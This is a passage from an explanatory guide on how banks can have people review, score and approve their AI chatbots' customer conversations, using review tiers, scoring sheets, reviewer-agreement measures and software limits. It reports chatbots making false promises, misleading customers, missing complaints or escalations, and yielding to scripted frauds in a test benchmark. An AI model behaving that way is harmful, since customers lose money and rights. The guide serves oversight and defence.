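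Disputed payments belong in Tier 2. A reviewer who reads the conversation the next business day still has most of the 10 days left, but the deadline may pass before anyone reads it in a monthly sample. If a thief may still be using the card or account, a person should take over at once. People also mishandle disputes. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, a 2021 article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, reported that examiners kept finding violations of the error rules. Reviewers therefore need training in those rules as much as the chatbot needs testing.

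### Investment recommendations

A broker's customer asks its chatbot whether to move their savings into the broker's technology fund. The chatbot replies, "With 20 years until you retire, the technology fund is a great choice for you." In the US, this is probably a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. The broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that the fund is in this customer's best interest, given the fund's risks and costs and the customer's finances and goals. It also may not put its own interests first. A chatbot can't provide that reasonable basis from the customer's retirement date alone.

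UK rules distinguish information from advice. A chatbot may explain what a fund charges and what it invests in. If it presents the fund as suitable for the customer, or bases a suggestion on their circumstances, it has made a personal recommendation, and the firm must have the right permission and assess suitability. The FCA has created a category between the two, called targeted support, which it scheduled to begin in April 2026. Under targeted support, firms with permission can suggest options designed in advance for a group of customers in similar positions. A chatbot that improvises a suggestion for one customer would not fit this category.

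It is hard to identify financial advice by looking for particular words. "Many people your age choose the technology fund" doesn't contain "recommend", but a customer could easily take it as advice. A broker also can't opt out of Regulation Best Interest by adding a disclaimer.

Off-the-shelf safety filters have been poor at catching these conversations. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available filters on data from Bloomberg, where most of the researchers worked. Testers had tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave, and trained annotators had labelled 5,898 of the testers' messages and 772 of the systems' answers as unsafe. With their standard settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe messages and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers.

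The filters' makers had designed them mainly to catch dangers such as violence, hate speech and sexual content, so almost none of the filters flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market. After the researchers added finance risks to the filters' instructions, one filter, ShieldGemma, caught 73% of the messages that sought financial advice or help with choosing a broker or a trade, up from almost none. But it also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 230,000 of the roughly 700,000 customer messages that the example bank receives each month.

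These filters are old, and the study covered investment management and capital markets rather than consumer finance. A newer filter, or one trained on a bank's own breaches, might do much better. A bank should test any filter on its customers' questions and its chatbot's answers before relying on it, since all four filters did worse on answers than on questions.

When a customer asks "what should I do?" and the chatbot's reply names an investment, the reply belongs in Tier 1. A qualified person should approve it before the customer sees it, because the bank can compensate a customer who trades on a bad recommendation but can't undo the trade. General explanations of how funds or retirement accounts work can go in Tier 3.

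### Credit applications and refusals

A lender's chatbot that tells a customer "You wouldn't qualify on that income, so I wouldn't bother applying" may be refusing credit under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender can give general information about its loans without the inquiry counting as an application. But if it evaluates what a customer has said about themselves, decides to decline, and tells them so, it has treated the inquiry as an application. It then generally has 30 days to notify the customer and must give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them.

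Vague explanations also cause trouble after a formal refusal. If a chatbot tells a customer that the bank turned them down for not meeting its internal standards, the reply isn't specific enough to serve as the legally required reason. An invented reason is worse, because the customer may spend months fixing the wrong problem. The safest design is for the chatbot to repeat the reasons in the official notice and offer a person for further questions.

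An April 2026 amendment narrowed Regulation B, a fair-lending rule that forbids lenders from discouraging people from applying on grounds such as race, sex or age. The ban now covers only statements of intent to discriminate, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. It previously also covered statements that created a negative impression. The amendment also removed the test under which a neutral policy could break the rule because of its unequal effects. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Two organisations sued on 29 October to challenge the amendment, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group whose lawyers represent them.

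A chatbot that steers older customers towards smaller loans could therefore have broken the discouragement rule in June but not in August. Treating applicants worse because of their age or race is still illegal. A reviewer will rarely see such treatment in a single transcript, because each conversation may look reasonable until someone compares it with what the chatbot told similar customers.

Conversations belong in Tier 2 if the chatbot comments on a customer's chances of getting credit or explains a refusal. The bank can usually correct a discouraging remark the next day by inviting the customer to apply. General questions about rates and required documents can go in Tier 3.

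### Complaints

UK firms must treat any expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service as a complaint if the customer alleges they have suffered, or may suffer, financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer can express it orally or in writing, needn't use the word "complaint", and doesn't have to be right. The firm generally has eight weeks to send a final response, or 15 business days for most complaints about payments. In that response, the firm must tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation.

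Language models are good at sounding sympathetic, which makes it easy to overlook a complaint they have missed. For example, a customer writes that they have asked three times for a refund of a duplicate charge and had to borrow money for rent. The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry about that! I completely understand how frustrating this must be," and explains how refunds work. The reply may be accurate and polite, but if the chatbot doesn't log the complaint, the firm is likely to miss its deadline for responding and the customer may never hear of the ombudsman.

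Complaints belong in Tier 2 because meeting the deadline matters more than how the reply is worded. The chatbot can acknowledge the complaint immediately, and a reviewer can check the next day that the firm has recorded it. US banks have no single deadline for complaints, but brokers must already identify complaints in their correspondence.

### Debt, hardship and distress

A customer writes that they have lost their job and can't make this month's payment. The chatbot replies, "Your minimum payment is $310 and is due on the 14th. Would you like to pay now?" The reply is accurate but doesn't help the customer. In the UK, it could also breach the FCA's consumer credit rules, which require lenders to treat customers in financial difficulty with forbearance, for example by considering lower payments or a pause in interest. A person should call the customer by the next business day, or take over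 the chat immediately if a payment is about to fall due.

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from threatening action they can't legally take or don't intend to take. If a collector's chatbot tells a customer "We'll take it out of your wages on Friday" when the collector has no court order, the collector has probably broken this rule. The Act mostly covers firms that collect other companies' debts, but a bank collecting its own loans must still avoid unfair and deceptive conduct.

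Debt collection conversations are also time-sensitive for legal reasons. If a customer disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the collector's required notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent verification. A message typed into the collector's own chat may count as writing. One person told the CFPB that they had received a notice for a debt they did not owe, and that the chat kept directing them to log in to an account they did not have. A collector with such a chatbot might never record the dispute and illegally continue collecting. A reviewer should read all such conversations the next business day, before the collector contacts the customer again.

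Distress can turn an ordinary request into a Tier 1 conversation. The FCA's guidance describes vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement or low financial resilience, make them especially susceptible to harm. If a widow asks how to stop her late husband's payments, a chatbot could tell her, "For security, please ask the account holder to log in." The Consumer Duty forbids unreasonable barriers like this. A person should take over when a customer mentions a recent death, appears confused about their money or seems at risk of harming themselves.

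Customers may not mention any of this, and a reviewer reading text can't hear distress in their voice. It is better to offer a person too often than to wait for an unmistakable sign. The CFPB cited a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot said they needed a human afterwards because it had not met their needs. The figure is from 2022 and covers chatbots generally, so it is weak evidence of how often today's bank customers need a person.

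### Insurance claims

After a pipe bursts, a policyholder asks whether their insurance will pay for a new kitchen floor. The chatbot answers, "Water damage isn't covered under your policy, so there's no need to file a claim." Many home policies exclude floods but cover burst pipes. If this is one of them, the chatbot has discouraged a claim the insurer should have paid. It has also misrepresented the policy, and state laws on unfair claims practices forbid that.

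State laws set different deadlines. In California, an insurer must generally acknowledge a claim and begin investigating within 15 calendar days of receiving notice, and must accept or deny the claim within 40 days of receiving proof. Notice can be oral or written, so the message about the pipe may have started the 15-day period even though the customer only asked a question.

The models in *CXBench* also had trouble with insurance tasks. They reached the right result in 113 of 140 runs, but only 25 runs also met all the requirements for the conversation. Yu and colleagues found that in 47 runs that otherwise ended correctly, the model checked whether the person reporting the claim had the authority to do so without first reading a summary of the policy. That requirement came from an insurer's workflow, not from law, but a chatbot that skips the policy is also more likely to misstate what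 it covers.

Conversations in which a customer reports a loss belong in Tier 2. If the chatbot says something wrong about cover, a reviewer can correct it the next day, as long as the customer hasn't yet thrown away damaged flooring or paid for repairs. If the customer needs somewhere to sleep that night, or the chatbot is about to deny the claim, a person should take over.

### Scams and instructions that move money

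A customer asks the chatbot to raise their transfer limit because a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team told them to move their savings to a safe account. The chatbot replies, "Done! Your new limit is $20,000." This is a well-known scam. The customer may lose the money within minutes, and reviewing the conversation later cannot reliably recover it.

The law may then require the bank to bear the loss. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have usually had to refund customers tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 and normally within five business days of a claim. In the US, Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers who send the payment themselves, but it does protect customers if a thief obtains their login details by fraud and uses those details to make the transfer. A chatbot that told US customers "You gave them your passcode, so we can't refund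 you" would be wrong in many cases and could stop them from pursuing a valid claim.

Tests suggest that a chatbot shouldn't deal with fraudsters without human help. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four chatbots that could use banking tools against 107 scripted frauds, and they resisted between 49% and 65% of them. These results are preliminary, with one attempt per fraud. In many of the scripts, the order of events determined whether a request was suspicious. For example, a transfer between two accounts with the same owner is routine unless the caller has already admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. A reviewer who approves an action therefore needs to see the whole conversation, not just the latest request.

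The same is true of changes to an account. Suppose someone gives the chatbot a new address and, a week later, asks for a replacement card. US identity-theft rules require the card issuer to verify the new address before sending the card. If the chatbot treats the two conversations separately and agrees to send the card, the issuer may mail it to a thief.

A person doesn't need to review every transfer, since banks' apps already let customers pay bills without one. The chatbot can prepare a routine payment and leave the customer to confirm the payee and the amount on the app's usual screen. *CXBench* used a similar process, in which software submitted a request only after the simulated customer had confirmed the details. Tier 1 can then be limited to large payments to new payees, higher limits, changes to contact details, and any conversation with signs of a scam. If there are signs of a scam,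 a person should take over and speak to the customer, because a fraudster may have told them how to answer the chatbot's warnings.

### Ten messages sorted into tiers

The table applies the method to ten messages that the example bank's customers might send, assuming that the bank also sells investments and insurance.

| Customer's message | What decides the tier | Tier and reviewer's task |
|---|---|---|
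| "What's my balance?" | Little harm, easy to correct | 3: sample |
| "Will I pay a fee if I use my card in Spain?" | Small loss that the bank can refund | 3: sample |
| "I don't recognise this $84 debit." | Starts the Regulation E clock | 2: check that the bank has registered the dispute |
| "I've asked three times for this refund and had to borrow for rent." | Starts a complaint deadline in the UK | 2: check that the bank has logged the complaint |
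| "Could I get a mortgage on $40,000 a year?" | A "no" may count as a refusal of credit | 2: check whether the chatbot judged the customer's chances |
| "A pipe burst. Does my policy cover the floor?" | May be notice of a claim | 2: check the answer against the policy |
| "Should I put my savings in your technology fund?" | The bank can't undo the trade | 1: approve the reply |
| "I've moved. Send a new card to this address." | A thief may receive the card | 1: verify before the card goes out |
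| "Your fraud team told me to move my money. Can you raise my limit?" | The money may be gone in minutes | 1: take over |
| "I've lost my job, I can't pay, and I don't see a way out." | Possible danger to the customer's life | 1: take over |

The $84 debit is in Tier 2, even though it is below the $500 threshold, because the customer could lose a legal right. A small change of wording can also move a message to another tier. If the customer going to Spain adds, "because last time you told me it was free and then charged me," the question becomes a possible complaint.

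The mortgage question is the hardest to place. The conversation could go in Tier 3 if the chatbot only lists the bank's general criteria, but a bank can't know in advance that the chatbot will stop there. Tier 2 is safer until reviewers have read enough of these conversations to know whether it does.

### The case for watching routine questions

The method can be criticised for considering harm to only one customer at a time. Mishandling a single balance or fee question does little harm, but these questions are so common that their total harm could exceed that of a few scams.

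Suppose someone enters the example bank's 3% fee for card payments abroad as zero in the chatbot's database. If 2,000 customers a month ask about the fee and each then spends $1,000 abroad, the bank charges each of them $30 after telling them there was no fee. That totals $60,000 a month, the same amount as twelve customers each losing $5,000 to a scam.

This is a good reason to review routine conversations, but not to approve them in advance. A mistake in the database is easy to find because it produces the same wrong answer every time. The 2,000 conversations are 2% of the month's total, so a random sample of 150 transcripts would include about three of them and have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample takes seven and a half hours. Once a reviewer notices the mistake, the bank can correct the database. It can then search its logs for everyone who received the wrong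 answer and refund them, but it can't do anything comparable for the twelve scam victims.

Reviewing a sample of conversations catches wrong fees only if reviewers check the chatbot's figures against the bank's official fee schedule, because a confident answer of "no fee" looks normal even when it is wrong. A bank can often find these mistakes sooner by asking the chatbot the most common fee questions whenever prices change.

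Sampling is much worse at finding scattered errors. If the database is right but the chatbot misreads one fee question in 200, only 10 of the 2,000 customers get a wrong answer, and a sample of 150 transcripts could easily miss them all. Their combined loss is $300 a month, so the bank can tolerate missing them. Balance questions need more care, because a chatbot that ignores a pending rent payment may lead a customer to overspend and miss the rent. The bank can prevent most of these errors without a reviewer by having software insert the available balance from the account.

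## Turning legal and business rules into checks a reviewer can apply

A bank needs to turn its chatbot rules into questions that different reviewers would answer the same way. Two reviewers can apply typical rules, such as "do not promise refunds" and "do not give advice", to the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts. If a customer reports a wrong charge and the chatbot replies, "You should see that money back in a few days," one reviewer may call this a promise and the other a forecast.

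Call centres already use such questions for their human staff. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that evaluators typically check less than 5% of calls against a standard list, with questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" Reviewers can easily agree on the answer to that question, but questions about refunds and advice take more work to write.

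### Four kinds of question

Most chatbot rules concern what the chatbot must not say, what it must say, what it may do, or when it must pass the customer to a person. The table shows both vague rules rewritten as questions of all four kinds.

| Kind of check | "Do not promise refunds" | "Do not give advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements | Did the chatbot say or imply that the customer would get money the bank had not approved? | Did it name an investment and present it as suitable for this customer? |
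| Required statements | Did it say who would decide, and by when? | If it described a fund, did it mention the fund's risks and charges? |
| Permitted actions | Did it do anything on the account besides registering the request? | Did it place or prepare a trade? |
| Required escalations | If the customer asked for a person, did it transfer them? | If the customer asked what to buy, did it offer a qualified adviser? |

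The original rules cover only the forbidden statements. A chatbot that ignores every refund request never promises a refund, so it would pass.

When a rule applies only in some conversations, reviewers should answer two questions, one about whether the rule applied and one about whether the chatbot followed it. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, collected rules from real contact centres and found that many pair a trigger with an action, such as transferring customers as soon as they ask for a person. If reviewers are asked only whether the chatbot escalated properly and their answers differ, the bank can't tell whether they disagree about what the customer asked for or about how the chatbot responded.

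Yang and colleagues also created conversations with deliberate breaches and required every breach to be visible in the text. A bank can similarly check whether reviewers can answer each of its questions from the transcript alone. They often can't answer questions about refunds, because only the bank's records show whether an employee approved the money. The bank should put those records beside the transcript so reviewers don't have to guess.

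The records must also be complete. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged 120 simulated airline and retail support conversations using the written policy, the full transcript and every change the chatbot had made to the customer's data. A check before the judging began showed that software had cut off some of the longer records.

### A scoring sheet for refunds

The example bank could replace "do not promise refunds" with a fuller rule. The chatbot may tell a customer about a refund decision only if the bank's records show that decision. Otherwise, it must register the request, say who will decide and by when, and pass the customer to a person if they ask for one or keep repeating the request. A reviewer can check this rule with six questions.

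| | Question | Breach if | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the chatbot say or imply that the customer would get a refund, credit or discount that the records do not show as approved? | Yes | Moderate, or serious above $500 |
| 2 | Did it say or imply that the customer would not get money back, although the records show no such decision? | Yes | Serious |
| 3 | If the customer asked for money back or said a charge was wrong, did the chatbot register the request? | No | Serious |
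| 4 | If it registered a request, did it say who would decide and by when? | No | Minor |
| 5 | Did it change anything on the account besides registering the request? | Yes | Moderate, or serious above $500 |
| 6 | If the customer asked for a person, or raised the same unresolved request three times, did the chatbot transfer them or book a call at a stated time? | No | Moderate |

"Serious" means the same here as in the tiers of conversation. A minor breach puts no money or right at risk, and a moderate breach falls in between. A breach on question 2 or 3 is always serious because some of the customers affected are disputing a payment and could lose a legal right if the bank never investigates.

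Reviewers answer the questions and note any amount, and the sheet determines the severity from those entries. This avoids asking reviewers to rate severity themselves, since people agree less often when they have to place something on a scale. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of how language models correct their own answers, two annotators agreed less on a five-level scale than on a two-way choice.

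A conversation gets the severity rating of its worst breach. A percentage score would be misleading, because a chatbot that failed to register a disputed payment would still score 83% if it passed on the other five questions.

A customer who paid a 3% fee abroad, after the chatbot had said there was none, asks for the $30 back. The chatbot apologises and promises half off next year's card fee. A reviewer looking for promises would notice the discount, which is a moderate breach under question 1. But the chatbot also never registered the request for the $30, which is a serious breach under question 3. Without the sheet, the reviewer might have missed this because the offer seemed so generous.

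The sheet needs to stay short. If extra questions raised the reading time per transcript from three minutes to four, a reviewer at the example bank would get through 1,800 a month instead of 2,400.

### Splitting a policy and putting it back together

Software can also do this splitting. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a method that turns a written policy into narrow questions for a small language model, plus ordinary code that combines the answers. One test used a customer support escalation policy under which the chatbot should connect customers with a person once they have raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A message doesn't count if it adds a requirement, a new question or information that changes the situation.

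The method split the policy into two yes-or-no questions:

- Did the customer raise the same unresolved request at least three times? The model reads the whole conversation to answer this.
- Does the chatbot's last reply connect the customer with a person? The model reads only that reply.

The code then compares the answers. If they match, the chatbot was right to escalate or right not to. A "yes" followed by a "no" means the chatbot failed to escalate when it should have, and a "no" followed by a "yes" means it escalated needlessly. A bank should record both answers, because it will usually care more about missed escalations than needless ones.

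The method starts with the whole policy as a single question. A strong model analyses the mistakes this question produces on human-labelled conversations, then rewords or splits it. Other models generate difficult new conversations to expose gaps, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds.

Mazza and Levi tested the result on 286 conversations. The chatbot had acted correctly in 51% of them, so a model that always answered "correct" would have scored 51%.

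| Model answering the questions | Whole policy at once | Best rewording of the whole policy | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 65% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 86% | 95% | 87% |

Splitting the policy helped every model, and it helped more than rewording did. AFlow, an older method that also builds programs out of several model calls, did better than SCOPE with two of the three models. AFlow had an advantage because its models could reason in writing before they answered.

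How the answers are combined probably matters too. Mazza and Levi also tried a checklist method that scores each conversation by its share of "yes" answers. It reached only 58%, 66% and 70%, little or no better than using the whole policy at once. Its questions also differed, so the scoring may not be the only reason for the weak results.

A bank could use such a program to flag conversations for review. The results are only indirect evidence about human reviewers, who may handle a long policy better than a small model does. But reviewers can answer the same questions and use their answers to show exactly why a conversation failed.

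A question can also fail to match the rule it came from. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer asks three times for a refund for a blender that never arrived. In the second request, the customer adds that the tracking page now shows a signature for the parcel. The case is now a disputed delivery rather than a lost parcel, so under the policy that message doesn't count and the chatbot didn't have to escalate. But the software's version of the exception covered only information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs. The customer still needed a refund, so the program counted all three messages and wrongly marked the chatbot down. People who write scoring sheets can make the same error, so someone who knows the rule should test the questions on borderline cases.

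Borrowed questions may also have been written for a different rule. The program counts a reply as an escalation if it tells the customer that a person will be in touch. That is probably too vague to satisfy California's AB 1609, so for question 6 on the refund sheet, reviewers count a call only if the chatbot books it for a stated time.

### Measuring whether two reviewers agree

Before relying on a sheet, the bank should have two reviewers apply it separately to the same transcripts. For example, Ana and Ben might each answer question 1 for 100 transcripts, which would take each of them about five hours.

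| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 85 transcripts, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of transcripts on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

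Ana said "yes" 30% of the time and Ben 25%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 7.5% of the transcripts (0.30 × 0.25) and "no" to 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), so p_e is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Researchers often aim for around 0.7, but no single threshold suits every question. The raw counts are just as informative here, since at least one reviewer saw a breach in 35 transcripts, but both saw one in only 20 of these.

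Reviewers tend to agree more when the questions are narrow. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, two annotators agreed in all 60 conversations on whether the chatbot had asked one particular question. On another set of 60 they agreed on 55, and disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the threshold for escalation. Seven annotators in *TRACE Bench* (2026) judged whether role-playing chatbots had met 600 narrow checklist items, and reached 0.73 on a version of kappa for larger groups. The two people in Im's study judged whether the chatbot had complied with an entire policy, and they agreed on only 65% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.32. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different material.

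The choice of transcripts also affects the result. At the example bank, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have about an 82% chance of containing no serious breach, and reviewers could then agree on nearly everything without showing that they can recognise one. The bank should add conversations with known or suspected breaches, or write examples that contain them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, used such a mix. An automated judge had marked 51 of the 108 cases as failures, and two human raters agreed on 96 of the 108.

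Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same. In *IDEA2* (2026), four people rated draft questions for a scientific data model and agreed 89.8% of the time, but a version of kappa was only 0.18 because 93.4% of the ratings were "accept". Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which falls less in such cases but can make agreement look too good. If Ana and Ben each mark two breaches in 200 routine transcripts, with no overlap, they agree on 98% of the transcripts and their AC1 is 0.98, although they disagree about every suspected breach. Their kappa is about −0.01, which describes the problem much better.

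### What to do when agreement is low

The bank should calculate agreement for each question separately, since one bad question can hide among five good ones. The two reviewers can then go through their disagreements and find the cause:

- If one of them overlooked a sentence, the reviewer needs practice.
- If they read the rule differently, the question needs rewording, ideally with an example from each side of the line.
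- If they guessed at a fact, the bank needs to show them the missing record.

The two reviewers should then score new transcripts separately. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations with investment advisers, followed a similar procedure. Two annotators labelled a trial set independently, used their disagreements to improve the guidelines, and repeated this until their agreement was stable. Two other people later labelled a tenth of the material to check that the guidelines also worked for newcomers. A bank needs that check too, because two reviewers who have talked for hours may agree with each other even if the scoring sheet is unclear to anyone else.

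One meeting may not be enough to get reviewers to apply a rule consistently. After Im's two annotators met to discuss the policy question, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.31. Both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%.

They had also changed the rule to count a conversation as compliant if everything was in order at the end, even if the chatbot had made a mistake and corrected it along the way. This makes the question easier to answer, but it could be wrong for a bank, because a customer may act on a false statement before the chatbot corrects it. Someone responsible for compliance should therefore approve any change that reviewers make to a question so that they can agree on the answer.

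If reviewers still disagree after several attempts, the question probably needs expert judgment. They can mark the conversation as doubtful and leave the decision to a compliance specialist.

### Rules that software should enforce

Reviewers shouldn't have to check question 5 in every transcript, because the bank knows in advance what the chatbot may do in a refund conversation and can use software to block everything else.

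*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb rebuilt its customer support chatbot. The old version used one language model both to decide what to do and to write the reply. In the new version, a large model chooses from a fixed set of tools and actions, such as starting a cancellation or transferring the customer to a person. A smaller model then writes the reply, but it can't choose a different action. Airbnb's systems supply the list of actions available to that customer at that moment, and ordinary code checks that any action in the reply is on the list.

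The company ran about 1,000 past customer turns through both versions of the chatbot. The old version referred to an invented action in 2.14% of them, and the new version in none. The 0% covers only what would have reached customers, since the model can still attempt an invalid action, which the code then blocks and logs.

At the example bank, the list for a refund conversation might contain three actions: register the request, show its status, and transfer the customer. Whatever the customer said, the chatbot could not pay a refund unless an employee approved it and the bank's system added that payment to the list.

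The design also separates actual transfers to a person from replies that only mention one. Airbnb's old chatbot could say that an agent would help without arranging a transfer. In a live test, the share of replies offering to connect the customer with a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49% under the new design, while the share of customers actually transferred barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

Software can also enforce other parts of the sheet. Whenever the chatbot registers a request, the software can add a standard sentence saying who will decide and by when, which satisfies question 4. A button that connects the customer with a person covers the simplest part of question 6. Reviewers still need to check conversations where the customer never pressed the button or the chatbot did not recognise a refund request.

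### What these checks miss

A chatbot can take an action that the rules permit and still get the details wrong. Im tested a simple check that compared whether a request called for a change to the customer's data with whether the chatbot had made one. It caught all 11 cases in which the chatbot made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. But it missed 25 cases in which a change was needed and the chatbot got the content or timing wrong. A bank's software should therefore also check the amount, the account and the customer's identity against the bank's records.

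Checks can block legitimate requests too. Im also had a language model approve each change before it went through. In one case, the model repeatedly rejected a valid change to an order because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared 950 characters into the record, but the software passed only the first 800 to the model.

Airbnb's code can check that the chatbot is using a real item of customer data, but not that it states the value correctly. Zhao and colleagues list this as a remaining risk. A bank's chatbot could refer to the right account and give the wrong balance, unless code, rather than the chatbot, inserts the figure.

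Wording is even harder to control. Zhao and colleagues also found that restricting what the chatbot could do did not measurably change how often its replies risked making a false promise. The rate was 1.2% in both versions.

Some of the most misleading replies contain nothing false. Suppose the chatbot registers a refund request and writes, "Good news! Your refund request is now being processed." The action was on the list and the sentence is true, but many customers would think the money was on its way. Or suppose a customer asks for a safe place to keep emergency savings, and the chatbot replies that the technology fund rose 30% last year. The figure may be correct, but the reply leaves out that the fund could lose as much the next year.

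For such replies, a reviewer can write one sentence stating what the customer would probably believe after reading them, then compare it with the records. In the refund example, the customer believes the bank has agreed to pay, but the records show only a request. That is a breach under question 1, which covers what the chatbot implied as well as what it said. Reviewers may still disagree about what a customer would believe, so the bank should measure their agreement separately for implied and explicit promises.

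## Approving replies before they are sent and taking over live conversations

A reviewer can use the same scoring sheet on a draft reply, a live conversation or a finished transcript. Checking earlier can prevent more harm, but it may keep the customer waiting and requires staff to be available when the customer writes.

### The three points of review compared

The table shows what it would take for the example bank to cover all 100,000 conversations a month at each point.

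| | Pre-send approval | Live supervision | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | A false statement or harmful action, before it affects the customer | Whatever the chatbot would have done next | The same breach with other customers |
| Added delay | At least 26 seconds a reply, or 3 minutes a conversation | None until a reviewer steps in | None |
| Reviewer time for full coverage | At least 5,000 hours a month | 13,300 hours watching one conversation at a time, or 3,300 watching four | 5,000 hours a month |
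| When reviewers must work | Whenever the chatbot is open | Whenever the chatbot is open | Any time before a deadline passes |

The approval figures divide the 3 minutes it takes to read a transcript among seven replies. They are minimums because they exclude any time reviewers spend waiting between drafts or rereading earlier messages.

Customers would often wait longer than 26 seconds for a reviewer to approve a reply. In an 8-minute conversation, the chatbot normally replies about every 69 seconds, and approval would lengthen that to about 94 seconds. A reviewer handling three such conversations at once would have to review a draft every 31 seconds, with about five seconds to spare. Whenever two customers wrote at the same moment, one would have to wait while the reviewer checked the other's draft.

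Live supervision avoids this delay, but a reviewer can rarely stop a particular reply. Zhao and colleagues report that half of the replies from Airbnb's new chatbot took less than 4.8 seconds and 90% took less than 6.5. Nobody can read a customer's message, find the error in the answer and object in that time, especially while watching three other conversations. A reviewer can still keep a conversation from getting worse after the first mistake.

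Using any one method for every conversation is therefore a poor use of staff, and a bank will normally combine them. Suppose 2% of the example bank's conversations reach Tier 1, where harm is serious and hard to undo, and each needs one approval from a reviewer who has read the whole exchange. That takes 100 hours a month instead of 5,000, and customers in the other 98% of conversations get their answers without waiting.

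### How pre-send approval works

A customer asks whether to move their savings into the bank's technology fund. Under pre-send approval, the reply goes through these steps:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply, and the software holds it. The customer sees a message that an employee is checking the answer.
2. Filters reject drafts that break simple rules, such as one that names a fund the bank doesn't sell.
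3. The draft reaches a reviewer who is qualified for the topic. The screen shows the conversation, the draft, the texts the chatbot drew on, the customer's records and any action that would follow.
4. The reviewer sends the draft, edits it, writes a new one or takes over the conversation.
5. The software checks any edited version again, sends it, and stores both the draft and the final reply.

A reviewer's approval should apply only to the exact text and action reviewed. If the customer adds "I'll need the money in March" while the draft is waiting, the software should withdraw the draft and have the chatbot write another. If no reviewer responds in time, the software should never send the unapproved draft by default. It can apologise for the delay and offer a call at a stated time.

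Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tested something close to pre-send approval. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job. The company randomly gave about half of them software that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

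Access to the drafts cut the time needed to identify the problem by about 8% and the length of the whole chat by about 1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. The gains were small partly because workers used the drafts in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Service got worse among the fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings, who took longer to return to the chat after switching to another customer and had more customers come back.

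Alibaba's workers sent drafts unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Unedited use grew steadily during the trial, while edited use hardly changed. The drafts may have been good, so this doesn't show that workers had stopped reading them, but a bank shouldn't treat a click on "send" as proof that someone checked the reply. The trial is also an imperfect comparison for a bank, because Alibaba's workers could ignore a draft, while a bank's reviewer has to deal with every one.

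### Approving only the risky part

Waiting for approval is easier on customers if they don't have to stay in the chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to arrange this, from a medical experiment at Google. The chatbot asks patients about their symptoms but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second model checks each message and removes any such advice. When the conversation ends, the software writes a structured summary and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician then edits and authorises the message, or arranges to speak to the patient.

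The researchers tried this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Independent physicians rated the chatbot's questioning and proposed plans above those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians who worked under the same restrictions. Reviewing a case also took less time than a full consultation had taken in earlier research. However, the clinicians were not used to the restrictions, so Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates how well clinicians can perform.

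A bank could divide investment conversations in the same way. The chatbot would ask about the customer's goals, savings, debts and time horizon, and explain in general terms how funds work. It would hold back any suggestion of what to buy until a qualified adviser had approved it, perhaps an hour later, so the adviser would check one message instead of seven.

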